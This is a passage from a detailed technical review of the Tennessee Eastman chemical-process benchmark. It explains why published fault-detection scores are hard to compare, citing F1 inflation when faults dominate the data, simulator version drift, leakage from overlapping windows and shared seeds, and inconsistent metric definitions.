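| Standard faulty runs, plus one normal run for every 20 | 79.4% | 0.885 | 27 |
| Standard faulty runs (800 of 960 samples faulty) | 83.3% | 0.909 | 25 |
| Seven faulty samples for each normal one | 87.5% | 0.933 | 11, four of them barely |
| One normal run for every 20, with faulty runs counted as faulty throughout | 95.2% | 0.976 | None |

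There is some evidence that the last row is plausible. In the supplement to a later paper, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) plot a test run of Fault 7 and write that "the entire run is considered faulty", although the plotted pressure behaves normally until about sample 170. The caption may just be imprecise. But if the 2023 labels also marked entire runs as faulty, no method in the table would have beaten a program that ignores the plant's data.

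None of the simple layouts gives seven eighths exactly, and eight methods scored below 0.9333. Both facts count against the explanation that the tied methods flag every sample. A method can always flag everything, so if its threshold is chosen on the same samples it is scored on, it can never score below 0.9333. The lower scores may come from how Hartung's group tuned the methods. They split the test data into five parts, tuned on one and scored on others, and the best threshold for one part can do slightly worse on another. Even so, a tie among eight methods, including an untrained network, is hard to explain in any other way.

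### Why a good detector can lose to one that flags everything

F1 barely punishes false alarms when normal samples are scarce. Write d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

F1 = 2dp / (dp + p + f(1 − p))

and this is higher than the score for flagging everything only if

d > p + f(1 − p)

With p = 0.875 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a detector has to catch more than 88.1 percent of the faulty samples to beat a program with no skill.

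The three hard faults, 3, 9 and 15, make it almost impossible for a detector with few false alarms to beat the F1 of 0.933 that comes from flagging every sample. Most engineers would be happy with a detector that is perfect on the other 17 faults and has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If it also flags 5 percent of the samples in the three hard faults, its detection rate over all 20 faults is 85.75 percent and its F1 is 0.920. A tuning procedure that looks for the best F1 would therefore lower this detector's threshold until it flagged nearly every sample, and the resulting F1 would look like an ordinary good score.

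The top score is ambiguous in the same way. BeatGAN ranked first with an F1 of 0.9699. At p = 0.875, a detector can get that score by catching 94.2 percent of faulty samples with no false alarms, or by catching every faulty sample while flagging 43 percent of the normal ones. An operator could use the first detector but would switch off the second within a day because of its false alarms.

In the paper that introduced the TimeSeAD library, Wagner, Michels and colleagues (2023) found related problems in other data sets for detecting anomalies in time series. They warn that some common scoring practices favor random predictions. They also suggest that a test set with more than 10 percent anomalies may already be too dense, because anomalies are supposed to be rare. The standard Tennessee Eastman test run is 83 percent faulty.

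The tied methods do better than chance. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about p, which is 0.875 here, while the eight tied methods range from 0.962 to 0.981 and the untrained network gets 0.979. Random weights probably produce much the same output whatever the input, so the network's reconstruction error is roughly the distance between a sample and the plant's normal averages. This is a crude detector, but it works on faults that push the plant far from normal. The untrained network's result casts doubt on the value of the training that the 16 methods ranked below it received.

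### Whether the order survives a second test

If a ranking reflects real differences between methods, it should stay much the same when someone repeats the test. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, tested 30 methods on the simulated plant, including 24 from the 2023 comparison. They did not include the 2023 winner or the untrained network.

The best F1 this time was 0.911, and the top nine methods were within 0.011 of each other. TCN-S2S-P, a forecasting method, went from 23rd on F1 in 2023 to 4th, and LSTM-VAE went from 11th to 1st. Across the 24 methods in both comparisons, the rank correlation between the two F1 orders is 0.31, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For AUPRC, it is 0.78.

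Besides chance, the two experiments differ in how they compute the scores. The 2026 paper uses versions of both scores that compare whole stretches of time instead of single samples, and its tuning may differ too. But these changes affected both scores, and only the order of methods by F1 did not hold. We would expect this if the best F1 often comes from a threshold low enough to flag almost everything, while the underlying scores still rank the samples sensibly.

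Changing the plant alters the ranking much more. Muraleedharan, Hartung and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Anomaly Detection on Real Process Data*, trained 22 of the methods on data from a small distillation column that ran only on water. The scores separated the methods clearly, with F1 from 0.08 to 0.91, but the order was very different from the earlier one. BeatGAN fell from 1st to 10th, and MTAD-GAT rose from 21st to 1st. The rank correlation with the simulated plant is −0.16, which for 22 methods is indistinguishable from zero.

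The water column's ranking isn't necessarily the right one. Muraleedharan and colleagues had only five training runs of about 1,000 time steps each, and they suspect the winning methods did well because those methods cope better with little data. MTAD-GAT, which won with 0.911, scored 0.478 on water data in the 2026 paper, which used a different version of F1.

In 2026, Hartung and colleagues reported that average F1 fell from 0.859 on the simulated plant to 0.532 on three sets of data from real pilot plants. They conclude that real faults are harder to detect because they develop gradually, controllers mask them, and real sensors are noisier. Their comparison overstates some of these differences. It describes the simulated plant as often running without feedback control, but that plant shuts down without controllers. It also describes the simulated faults as steps, but only 7 of the 21 are.

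Much of the fall also comes from the far lower share of faulty samples in the pilot-plant data, which reduces F1 even if the detectors are equally good.

| Test data | Faulty share | F1 of flagging everything | Average F1 of the 30 methods | Average AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated plant | 83% in a standard run | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.906 |
| Butanol and water | 41% | 0.582 | 0.538 | 0.376 |
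| OME (a family of ethers) | 36% | 0.529 | 0.629 | 0.491 |
| Water | 25% | 0.400 | 0.428 | 0.216 |

Between the simulated plant and the real ones, the F1 from flagging everything falls by about 0.41 on average, and the methods' F1 falls by 0.33. The AUPRC results are more worrying. Random scoring would get an AUPRC about equal to the faulty share of the data, and on butanol and water the average method scored slightly below that. These baselines use the ordinary formulas, which the paper's time-aware scores don't follow exactly, so the comparisons are only a guide. The best methods did better than the average. On OME, for example, the top F1 was 0.718.

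So the real data do not yet rank methods reliably, and neither does the simulated plant. A lower average score does not by itself mean that a test is harder, just as high scores on the old data were not evidence of good detectors.

### A small change in the simulated plant

Scores can also depend on simplifications in the simulator. The original model uses the liquid's temperature for the whole vessel, which smooths out quick changes in the vapor. In *Fault Detection Analysis Before and After Dynamic Model Reforming*, Chen, Wang and Luo (2019) ran the PCA detector with T² and Q on both the original model and a version with a separate energy balance for the vapor.

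The two versions settle at almost identical valve positions, but a detector trained on normal data from one flagged every normal sample from the other. PCA learns how the variables move together, and the added physics changes those relationships.

Training and testing on the same version of the plant gives a fairer comparison. For Fault 4, a sudden warming of the reactor's cooling water, the accuracy of T² fell from 98.4 percent on the original plant to 60.8 percent on the more realistic one. Accuracy is the share of all 960 samples, including normal ones, that the detector classifies correctly. A detector that flagged every sample as faulty would therefore score 83.3 percent, which is higher than T² scored on the more realistic plant.

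The paper concludes that detection methods will be less effective on real plants than the literature reports, but its other results are milder. The accuracy of Q on Fault 4 fell from 99.5 to 98.6 percent, so an operator watching both statistics would have noticed the fault just as well. Chen and colleagues also trained a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on labelled examples of normal operation, Fault 4 and Fault 5. Its accuracy fell from 94 to 88.5 percent because it mistook more Fault 4 samples for Fault 5, which affects the condenser's cooling water instead of the reactor's. In both versions, it correctly separated all 160 normal samples from the 800 faulty ones.

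They then shrank four faults to test the method on small ones. Accuracy hardly changed on Fault 1, but it fell from 80.0 to 49.7 percent on Fault 5, from 96.8 to 46.7 percent on Fault 11, and from 98.3 to 57.1 percent on Fault 3.

The Fault 3 figures are very odd. A detector with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and no ability to detect Fault 3 would classify 152 normal samples and 40 faulty ones correctly, for an accuracy of 20 percent, and PCA usually scores close to that. Chen and colleagues got 98.3 percent on a Fault 3 that they had made smaller than usual, while Bin Shams's charts needed more than 100 hours to detect the full-sized one. Chen and colleagues don't comment on the discrepancy. A different control scheme might explain some of it, since controllers determine how much of a fault reaches the measurements, but so might an error in how they set up the fault. Until someone repeats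 the experiment, the drop on Fault 4 is evidence that one statistic can depend heavily on a simplification in the simulator, but it is weak evidence of how far published scores in general would fall.

### Why researchers kept using it

*Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* (2025) describes the Tennessee Eastman data as the only larger data set that had been available for developing and testing machine-learning detectors on chemical processes. The shortage of data matters more for neural networks than for older statistical methods, which need data mainly for testing. Companies usually keep real plant data private, according to *NoBOOM* (2025), a collection of labelled data from real chemical processes. Hartung and colleagues cite a review that found only 12 percent of the methods it covered had been applied to real industrial data. They attribute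 the Tennessee Eastman simulation's lasting popularity to its realistic layout, random disturbances and public availability.

Habit probably also plays a part. Melo, Câmara and Pinto (2024), in *Data-Driven Process Monitoring and Fault Diagnosis*, suggest that historical bias partly explains why methods like PCA dominate the field's literature. Test data can persist for the same reason, since a new paper needs earlier scores for comparison and those scores come from the old plant. *Bridging the Gap in Chemical Process Monitoring* (2025) argues that this pattern leads researchers to optimize algorithms on simulated benchmarks, while plants need simpler methods that operators can interpret.

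A reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark is that a common reference lets researchers compare methods on more than accuracy. Yin, Ding and colleagues (2012), in *A comparison study of basic data-driven fault diagnosis and process monitoring methods*, used the plant to compare the basic statistical methods, including the conditions each one needs and how much computing it takes. When two methods differ by a fraction of a point, the one that needs less computing is usually the better choice, and a shared test is a good way to identify it.

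Most benchmarks are fixed collections of data, and researchers who tune method after method against the same test set may end up fitting its quirks. Tennessee Eastman has a simulator, so anyone who doubts a score can generate a new run with a new random seed after the method is final. If the score holds, the method had not merely adapted to the noise in the original data.

Image classification offers some reassurance about heavy reuse of a test set, though the evidence dates from 2019. By then researchers had competed for almost a decade on two collections of labelled pictures, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built new test sets for both by closely following the original procedures. The classifiers did worse on the new pictures but ranked in almost exactly the same order. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain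 of more than a point on the new one, so the later models lost the least, even though they had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test.

This suggests that reuse alone need not scramble a ranking, but it applies only partly to the Tennessee Eastman plant. The closest equivalent to the new picture sets would be new runs of the same simulated faults, and the 2026 rerun's AUPRC correlation of 0.78 is compatible with a similar result there. A real distillation column is a different process with different faults, which is a much bigger change than a fresh set of pictures. New random seeds can't test the effect of that change or correct a score that rewards flagging everything. To correct such a score, a paper has to report what flagging everything would have scored on the same samples.

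## How did one benchmark become many different tests?

The benchmark had only one test run per fault, so several groups have generated more. Each group also changed something else, such as the run length, the hour at which the fault starts, the list of faults or the choice of variables, but all of these data sets are still called Tennessee Eastman.

A test's protocol is everything that determines how researchers run and score it, including the data version and the alarm threshold. Protocol drift occurs when the protocol changes but the benchmark's name stays the same, so scores reported under that name can come from different tests.

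### A new simulator and a second Fault 21

The University of Illinois released its simulation code along with the data files, so other researchers could generate as many runs as they liked, with no requirement that they all do it the same way.

In 2015 Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali published a revised simulator, which runs in the modeling software Simulink. According to *Benchmarking Domain Adaptation for Chemical Processes on the Tennessee Eastman Process* (Montesuma, Mulas and colleagues, 2023), the revision added measurements and eight faults, all random variations in feed temperature, feed flow or cooling water flow.

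The new faults are numbered 21 to 28, but the Illinois group had already used 21 for a stuck valve on the combined A and C feed. In the 2015 simulator, Fault 21 is a random variation in the temperature of the A feed. Readers therefore need to know which simulator produced the data to interpret a detection rate for Fault 21.

Downs and Vogel did not disclose the causes of Faults 16 to 20, but Montesuma and colleagues list Faults 16, 17 and 18 as changes in heat transfer in the stripper's steam heating, the reactor and the condenser, respectively. Knowing these causes makes no difference to a program that learns from data alone, but it could help an engineer who picks variables by hand, as Bin Shams and colleagues did for Faults 3, 9 and 15.

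### Five hundred runs of each fault

*Additional Tennessee Eastman Process Simulation Data for Anomaly Detection Evaluation* (Rieth, Amsel and colleagues, 2017) fixed the shortage of runs. It contains 500 training runs and 500 test runs for each of 20 faults, and the same number for normal operation. It keeps the 52 variables and 3-minute sampling of the Illinois files. Training runs last 25 hours, and faults start after 1 hour. Test runs last 48 hours, and faults start after 8 hours, as in the Illinois test files.

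The Illinois training files last 25 hours by one description and have 480 rows by another, probably because the fault starts after 1 hour. Twenty-five hours of data would be 500 samples, and dropping the hour before the fault leaves 480.

If chance typically moves the detection rate on a single run by 4.6 points, as in the earlier example, it moves the average over 500 independent runs by about 0.2 points. Researchers can also score whole runs instead of samples, which makes little sense with only one run per fault.

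The Rieth data have no Fault 21 of either kind, so nobody can reproduce an old 21-fault average on them, and a 20-fault average isn't the same quantity.

### Six operating modes and four strengths

The earlier files also cover only one way of running the plant. *An extended Tennessee Eastman simulation dataset for fault-detection and decision support systems* (Reinartz, Kulahci and Ravn, 2021) covers all 28 faults in six operating modes. The modes are three ratios of product G to product H, each run at a standard and a maximum production rate. Every run lasts 100 hours, and the fault starts after 30. The dataset also includes simulated setpoint changes and transitions between modes.

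With 500 runs for every fault in every mode, the dataset has 84,000 single-fault runs. Montesuma and colleagues report that each set of 500 has 100 runs with the fault at a quarter of its full strength, 100 at half, 100 at three quarters and 200 at full strength. An average over all 500 therefore mixes four versions of the fault, and using only the full-strength runs makes the test easier.

Some runs also end early because the fault forces the plant to shut down. For each fault, Montesuma's group kept only the first 100 completed runs at the highest strength. This is convenient, but it removes the most violent episodes.

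Liu, Li and He (2023) released another six-mode collection in *Multi mode Fault Diagnosis Datasets with TE process*, so even "the multimode Tennessee Eastman data" can refer to more than one dataset.

### How the start time changes the score

The fault's start time and the run's end time determine how many faulty samples a detector gets.

Suppose one detector takes 5 hours to notice a fault and then flags every sample. Another notices the fault at once but loses it after 5 hours, when the controllers have compensated. Neither raises false alarms. Their detection rates depend on the data set:

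| Data | Faulty hours per run | Detector that starts after 5 hours | Detector that stops after 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieth, training runs | 24 | 79.2% | 20.8% |
| Illinois and Rieth, test runs | 40 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Reinartz | 70 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| 200-hour runs with the fault at hour 100 | 100 | 95.0% | 5.0% |

The slow detector gains 7.5 points between the Illinois layout and the last row without getting any faster.

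Gao, Wang and Chen (2024) simulated their own runs for *Autoencoder-assisted Feature Ensemble Net for Incipient Faults*, the source of the last row. They wanted to detect Faults 3, 9 and 15 without training on faulty data, and they report an average accuracy above 96 percent on the three. A longer run suits that purpose because a method that accumulates evidence needs time, as Bin Shams's charts did on Fault 3, but it also means the result can't be compared with scores from the 40-hour test.

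Gao and colleagues also ran ordinary detectors on their data, and the results suggest that the easy faults changed too. Fault 5 is a sudden change in the temperature of the condenser's cooling water. On the Illinois data, Chiang and Braatz's detector flagged every faulty sample of Fault 5. On the new data, Gao and colleagues' PCA detector flagged only 3.35 percent of the 2,000 faulty samples, compared with 1.70 percent of normal samples.

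Their detector was not plain PCA, so a closer comparison is useful. ICE, the software library mentioned earlier, has a documentation page with published PCA results on the original data. The rows of its table seem to be off by one. The rates near zero are in rows 2, 8 and 14, where one would expect 3, 9 and 15. The column for one recurrent network also has no entry in row 20, which would make sense if that row were Fault 21 and the network's data had only 20 faults. With the rows moved by one, the two sets of PCA results are:

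| Fault | PCA on the original data, from ICE's table | PCA on Gao's 200-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 33% | 92.4% |
| 11 | 20% | 98.2% |
| 12 | 97% | 46.5% |

The two PCA detectors may differ in their statistic, their alarm limit or the number of directions they keep. A looser limit alone can't explain the differences, because it would raise every rate, and here two rise and two fall. The Q statistic can catch faults that T² misses, which might account for the rises. The longer run might account for much of the fall on Fault 5. Fault 12 is harder to explain, because none of the other standard detectors that Gao's group lists caught more than 62 percent of it. Its random variation may affect the measurements differently in their simulation.

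*Fault Diagnosis across Heterogeneous Domains via Self-Adaptive Temporal-Spatial Attention and Sample Generation* (Li, Atoui and Li, 2025) also uses its own simulated data, generated with the 2015 simulator, and leaves out Faults 5 and 16 along with the usual three. This is consistent with Fault 5 having become hard to classify in newer simulations, though the researchers may have had other reasons.

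Fault 6, the loss of the A feed, has changed in another way. In the Illinois test file, the run continues for 40 hours after the fault. Gao's simulated plant could run for only 7 hours with the fault, and the reported percentages are consistent with a total of 143 samples. Montesuma's set has 2,900 series from the first operating mode, exactly 100 for each of the 28 faults and for normal operation. Under Montesuma's selection rule, the 100 runs of Fault 6 must have lasted the full 100 hours. If the full-strength fault always shuts the plant down, those runs contain weaker versions of it.

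### Ten protocols under one name

Recent papers also study different problems using the plant. Li's group wanted a classifier that learns some faults in one operating mode and recognizes them in another. Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula look for faults in unlabeled data that mixes normal and faulty operation (*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport*, 2025). Islam and Carden compare one detector for all products with a separate detector for each (*Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026).

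*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026) tests whether large language models can combine their own diagnosis with that of a conventional classifier. *LaplaceDiag* (Niggemann, 2026) tries to identify the valve responsible for a fault.

Five of the protocols below date from 2025 or 2026. Where a group reused a data set unchanged, the faults, variables and start time come from that data set.

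| Source | Data | Faults | Variables | Fault starts | Split | What gets a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Braatz (2002) | Illinois | 21 | 52 | 8 h | Normal run for training, other runs for testing | Sample |
| Hartung and colleagues (2023) | Rieth | 20 | 52 | 8 h | Normal data for training, test data in five parts | Sample |
| Montesuma and colleagues (2023) | Reinartz | 28 | 34 | 30 h | By operating mode | 30-hour series |
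| Gao and colleagues (2024) | Own 200-hour runs | 21 | 53 | 100 h | Normal run for training, other runs for testing | Sample |
| ICE | Reinartz | 28 | 52 | 30 h | 80/20 | Time step |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | Own 100-hour runs, six modes | 15, plus normal | No number in the setup | 30 h | By mode and fault | Window of 64 samples |
| Montesuma and colleagues (2025) | Reinartz, as prepared in 2023 | 28 | 34 | Cut at the fault | Unlabeled mix, one mode at a time | Window of 20 samples |
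| Islam and Carden (2026) | Reinartz, three modes | 28 | 52 | 30 h | Two thirds of normal data for training | Sample |
| Kim (2026) | Rieth | 6 classes | Numerical summary | 1 or 8 h, by file | 150 runs held back | Run |
| Niggemann (2026) | Rieth | 7 and 14 | No number in the setup | 1 or 8 h, by file | 83 runs per condition held back | Run, for each of three models |

No two rows are the same. Even the number of variables differs, depending on whether a study includes the stirrer speed and the 19 analyzer readings. The full set of measurements and manipulated variables has 53. Dropping the stirrer speed leaves the Illinois group's 52, dropping the analyzer readings leaves 34, and dropping both leaves 33. Without the analyzer readings, a method has to infer a change in the feed's composition from temperatures, pressures and flows.

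Two groups that start from the same Reinartz files can also disagree about which data count as normal. Montesuma's 2023 benchmark uses the 30 hours before each fault. Islam and Carden reject those hours because they may contain disturbances from the start of the simulation. They use the setpoint-variation runs instead, which they describe as stable. But according to Montesuma and colleagues, Reinartz's group changed the setpoint in those runs with a step or a ramp, so at least part of Islam and Carden's normal data may show the plant moving to a new setpoint. A detector trained on such data will probably treat more movement as normal.

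Small mistakes add to the differences. The 2025 paper by Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula describes each series as 600 hours long, with one reading an hour. In the source data set, each series has 600 readings taken 3 minutes apart, which cover 30 hours. The paper's "20-hour" windows are therefore 1 hour long, and a reader who rebuilt the test from the description alone would average the data over windows 20 times too long.

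Kim's entries show that a score can depend on a study's purpose. Kim's conventional classifier got 125 of the 150 runs right, or 83.3 percent, while Pal and colleagues reported 99.92 percent. Kim chose the classifier partly because it made enough mistakes to study. A classifier that was nearly always right would have left the language models few errors to correct.

### How overlapping windows leak the answer

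The split affects scores more than any other column in the table, because a bad split leaks test data into training, and a method with no skill can then score close to 100 percent.

Most neural networks for this plant read a window of consecutive samples rather than a single sample. Gui and Zhang's 2021 paper *Deep Metric Learning Model for Imbalanced Fault Diagnosis* describes the usual procedure, in which the window slides along the run by a fixed step and each window gets the label of its last sample.

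With windows of 64 samples and a step of one, a 2,000-sample run gives 1,937 windows. The window covering samples 1,001 to 1,064 shares 63 of its 64 samples with each of its immediate neighbors, which cover samples 1,000 to 1,063 and 1,002 to 1,065.

Now pool the windows and assign a random 80 percent to training and 20 percent to testing. Suppose the window at 1,001 lands in the test set. Each neighbor is in the training set with probability 0.8, so the chance that at least one of them is there is

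1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96

About 96 percent of test windows therefore have a near-copy in the training set. (The figure is 80 percent for the first and last windows of a run, which have only one neighbor.) Counting windows two steps away, which share 62 samples with the test window, raises the 96 percent to 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. A typical test window overlaps 126 others, about 101 of which are in the training set.

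A simple program can exploit this. For each training window, it averages each of the 52 variables and stores the averages with the window's label. For a test window, it computes the same averages, finds the closest stored set and copies its label.

Suppose the samples are independent, with a standard deviation of 1. The averages of two unrelated windows from the same operating conditions typically differ by √(2/64), or 0.18, in each variable. Neighboring windows share all but one sample, so their averages typically differ by only √2/64, or 0.022. Because the neighbor is typically eight times closer across all 52 variables, the program will nearly always find it.

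The copied label will also nearly always be right, because neighbors have different labels only at the moment the fault starts. The program would do almost as well on Fault 3 as on Fault 6, since it can recognize a stretch of one simulation by its noise without having to detect a fault. On a new run it would have no familiar noise to match, and its score on Fault 3 would drop sharply.

The three hard faults can also help readers spot leakage. If a method uses windows of about 3 hours of data and scores near 100 percent on Fault 3 when those windows are split at random between training and test sets, leakage is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough.

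Using windows that don't overlap helps, but only partly. Montesuma, El Habazi and Ngolè Mboula cut each 600-sample series into 30 such windows, but windows from the same run may still resemble each other because the plant drifts slowly and adjacent samples are correlated.

The reliable method is to split by run, assigning each run to training or testing before cutting it into windows, so that no test window comes from the same run as a training window. The Illinois and Rieth files are already separated this way, but leakage is a risk when someone pools the files, or takes only one, and splits the data again. An "80/20 split" is therefore an incomplete description. ICE's documentation gives this ratio for its 2,800 runs but not whether it applies to runs or windows. Dividing runs would leave 560 for testing.

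Scaling can leak information too, though usually much less. Islam and Carden computed the means and standard deviations for scaling from the training data alone. Montesuma's 2023 benchmark computes them over every series in an operating mode. That can be legitimate, since the benchmark allows methods to use unlabeled data from the mode they will be tested on. It would be a small leak in a test described as using no such data.

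A fixed start time creates another possible shortcut. In the Reinartz data, every fault starts at hour 30 in both training and test runs. A network with access to the time could learn that everything after sample 600 is faulty. This shortcut would fail on Rieth's data, where faults start at hour 1 in training and hour 8 in testing.

### Runs that may share a random seed

Splitting by run assumes that different runs are independent, which may not hold across faults in the Rieth data. Each run has a number from 1 to 500. Rieth and colleagues explain that the number stands for a state of the random number generator "from which a full TEP dataset was generated". This seems to mean that runs with the same number in the same file, such as run 17 of Fault 1 and run 17 of Fault 2, started from the same random state, though they don't say so outright.

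Two simulations with the same random state should be identical until the fault begins. Anyone with the training file can therefore test whether the faults share seeds by checking that the first 20 samples of run 1 match to the last digit across the 20 faults.

If runs with the same number share a random seed across faults, splitting the 10,000 faulty training runs at random can leak information from training into testing. Run 17 of Fault 1 might go to training and run 17 of Fault 2 to testing, although their first hour would be identical and much of the later noise might be too. Keeping all runs with the same number on the same side, whatever their fault, prevents this. Rieth's own training and test files already avoid the problem because the group used different seeds for the two.

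With shared seeds, the 10,000 runs would also contain only 500 independent patterns of noise, so an average over 20 faults would be less precise than one from 10,000 independent runs.

Identical noise in a normal run and a faulty one would also be useful. Subtracting the normal run from the faulty one would show what the fault did to the plant, which would be an excellent way to study how large an effect Fault 3 has. The shared noise is a problem only if the researcher doesn't know about it.

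### Reserved runs in LaplaceDiag

Niggemann's LaplaceDiag, from November 2026, illustrates both a careful split and its limits. The method learns from healthy runs how each valve affects the sensors. It estimates these effects again during a new run and identifies the valve whose effect has changed. Niggemann tested it on Fault 7, a loss of pressure in a feed, and Fault 14, a sticking valve on the reactor's cooling water. He used 100 healthy runs as a reference, 150 to set the alarm limit and 50 as a check.

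He reserved 83 test runs for each condition and fixed three trained models in advance. Each model diagnosed every run, giving 249 diagnoses per condition. At the end of each run, LaplaceDiag identified the right valve in 248 of 249 cases for Fault 7 and in all 249 for Fault 14. It raised a false alarm in 9 of the 249 healthy cases, or 3.6 percent, against a target of 5 percent.

Niggemann points out that the 249 judgments aren't independent, since they come from only 83 runs. If all 249 were independent, a perfect score would still be consistent with a true failure rate as high as 1.2 percent (at 95 percent confidence). With only 83 independent results, that limit rises to about 3.5 percent.

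He also writes that earlier access to the data within the project "cannot be excluded", which means someone may have seen the reserved runs before the design was final. The Rieth data have been public since 2017, so many groups are probably in the same position, but few say so.

As a further check, Niggemann ran the method on 80 runs that the project had definitely used before. It identified the right valve in 236 of 240 cases for Fault 7 and 237 of 240 for Fault 14. If the project had tuned it to those runs, the method should have scored higher on them than on the reserved runs, but it scored slightly lower. This is mildly reassuring, though it doesn't remove the doubt he raised, because the method would score well on both sets if the project had used both before. Only a test on freshly simulated runs would remove that doubt.

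### Whether the new versions restored comparability

Comparisons within each new data set have become more reliable. Researchers can use Rieth's 500 runs to measure small differences between methods, and Reinartz's modes to test whether a method works when the plant changes products.

Li describes two of the neural networks in their comparison as strong performers when the plant stays in one mode. On Li's own multimode data, when each mode supplied only some of the faults for training, the two averaged 35.8 and 35.7 percent accuracy, while Li's own method averaged 96.9 percent. No single-mode test could have shown this weakness. Some of the variety in the table is therefore useful, and requiring everyone to use one protocol would have led to fewer discoveries like this.

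Comparisons between papers have become harder because the new versions didn't replace the old one. Du's *Tennessee Eastman Process data set* is a copy of the Illinois files, last updated in December 2024. Its description lists 12 manipulated variables, which would make 53 columns, but the Illinois files have 52. Another upload, from June 2026, is titled *The Tennessee Eastman process (TEP)*. Its description doesn't identify the version, so a paper that cites it will tell readers very little about the test.

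Shared code should help, since it specifies details that papers leave out. The 2023 benchmark by Montesuma and colleagues is the best attempt so far, with published code and a prepared set of 17,289 series. But when Montesuma and two coauthors reused the prepared data in 2025, they chose one run per fault, cut the series into short windows and changed the task from naming faults to detecting anomalies. The scores in the two papers therefore can't be compared, even though they come from the same data.

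The ICE library shows how shared code can also spread confusion. Its page *Fault diagnosis datasets* offers the Reinartz data, the Rieth data and a cropped version of the Rieth data, but the link in the Reinartz entry leads to the older Illinois group's page. Its table of reference results comes from papers on the original data. Someone who trains a detector on the library's 100-hour runs and compares it with the results in that table would be comparing results from two different simulations, with the fault numbers apparently shifted by one.

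Simulators can provide "controlled and reproducible comparisons", as Hartung and colleagues say, but only if a paper states the version, the seeds and the split. On balance, the new versions have added to the confusion, mainly because all of them kept the old name.

Researchers who need a new protocol can make their results easier to compare with older ones by running a standard detector on it and reporting the result for every fault. Gao's group did this with PCA. Without those figures, readers could not have seen that Faults 5 and 12 may no longer be the faults that were easy to detect in older papers.

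## Why can two published detection rates not be compared?

Two groups can use the same version and split of the Tennessee Eastman data and still publish scores that can't be compared. They may calculate different quantities and call both a detection rate, set their alarm thresholds differently, or copy a competing method's score from a paper that used another protocol.

### One detector under nine measures

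Take the detector from the first example, which flagged 600 of the 800 faulty samples in a test run and 8 of the 160 normal ones. It has 600 hits (H), 200 misses (M), 8 false alarms (A) and 152 normal samples that it correctly left alone (C). In these terms the detection rate is H / (H + M) and the false-alarm rate is A / (A + C). The other common measures are:

accuracy = (H + C) / (H + M + A + C)

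average accuracy over classes = ½ × [H / (H + M) + C / (A + C)]

F1 = 2H / (2H + M + A)

The area under the precision-recall curve needs results at several thresholds. Suppose a stricter threshold flags 400 faulty samples and no normal ones, a looser one flags 700 and 60, and the loosest flags everything. For each threshold, take the detection rate R and the share of alarms that are correct, P. The area is the sum of (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) × Pₖ, which here is

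0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.987 + 0.125 × 0.921 + 0.125 × 0.833 = 0.966

Detection delay is the time from the start of the fault to the alarm, so it depends on what counts as an alarm. Suppose a detector flags the 21st faulty sample, probably by chance, and starts flagging steadily at the 101st. Its delay is 1 hour if a single flagged sample counts as an alarm, and 5.1 hours if an alarm requires three in a row.

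Finally, if the detector also names the fault and is right for 540 of its 600 hits, its diagnosis rate is 540/800.

| Measure | This detector | A program that flags every sample |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 75.0% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate | 5.0% | 100% |
| Accuracy over all samples | 78.3% | 83.3% |
| Average accuracy over the two classes | 85.0% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 85.2% | 90.9% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 96.6% | 83.3% |
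| Delay, one alarm | 1 hour | 0 |
| Delay, three alarms in a row | 5.1 hours | 0.1 hours |
| Diagnosis rate | 67.5% | Not applicable |

Excluding false alarms and delays, the detector's scores range from 67.5 to 96.6 percent, depending on the metric. The program with no skill beats it on detection rate, accuracy, F1 and both delays. Only the false-alarm rate, the average over classes and the area under the curve correctly rank the detector higher.

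Even "false-alarm rate" has two meanings. *Twin Transformer using Gated Dynamic Learnable Attention mechanism for Fault Detection* (Labbaf-Khaniki, Manthouri and Ajami, 2024) reports an average false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent for a neural network trained to sort samples into normal operation and 20 faults. For each of these 21 classes, the paper calculates the share of samples from all the other classes that the network wrongly put there, then averages the 21 results. But its table also shows that the network recognized only 75 percent of the normal samples, so it labelled the other 25 percent as faults, which is the false-alarm rate an operator would experience.

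With 21 classes of equal size, the false-alarm rate averaged over the classes always equals the overall error rate divided by 20. A program that guessed at random would have an average false-alarm rate of 4.8 percent while labelling 95 percent of normal samples as faults.

### How the threshold moves the score

When a fault shifts one normally distributed variable by two standard deviations, a detector flags 52 percent of the faulty samples if its limits are set so that normal data exceed them 5 percent of the time. With 1 percent limits, it flags 28 percent. For a shift of five standard deviations, the two rates are 99.9 and 99.2 percent. The choice of limit therefore mainly affects detection rates for moderate faults, which are the ones that separate the methods.

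Two detection rates may not be comparable even when both detectors were set for the same false alarm rate, because detectors often miss that target. In *Nonlinear Principal Component Analysis with Random Bernoulli Features for Process Monitoring*, Chen and Jiang (2025) set every method's limit for 1 percent false alarms, but the actual rates on their Tennessee Eastman test runs ranged from zero to 12.7 percent. Among the methods with under 5 percent false alarms, they marked the one with the highest detection rate as best. On Fault 20, their dynamic method caught 73.8 percent of faulty samples with 3.8 percent false alarms, while an older method, kernel PCA, caught 61.1 percent with 1.3 percent. Some of that lead probably comes from the looser limit. On Fault 11, one statistic of dynamic kernel PCA had no false alarms and no detections.

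Chen and Jiang repeated each experiment 500 times. However, kernel PCA has no random component, and all but one of its 42 false-alarm rates are multiples of 1/160 (allowing for rounding). This suggests that each fault had a single test run and that the repetitions averaged out only the randomness in the new methods. The dynamic method's false-alarm rate was 0.3 percent before Fault 6 began and 8.8 percent before Fault 9 began, although the plant was running normally both times.

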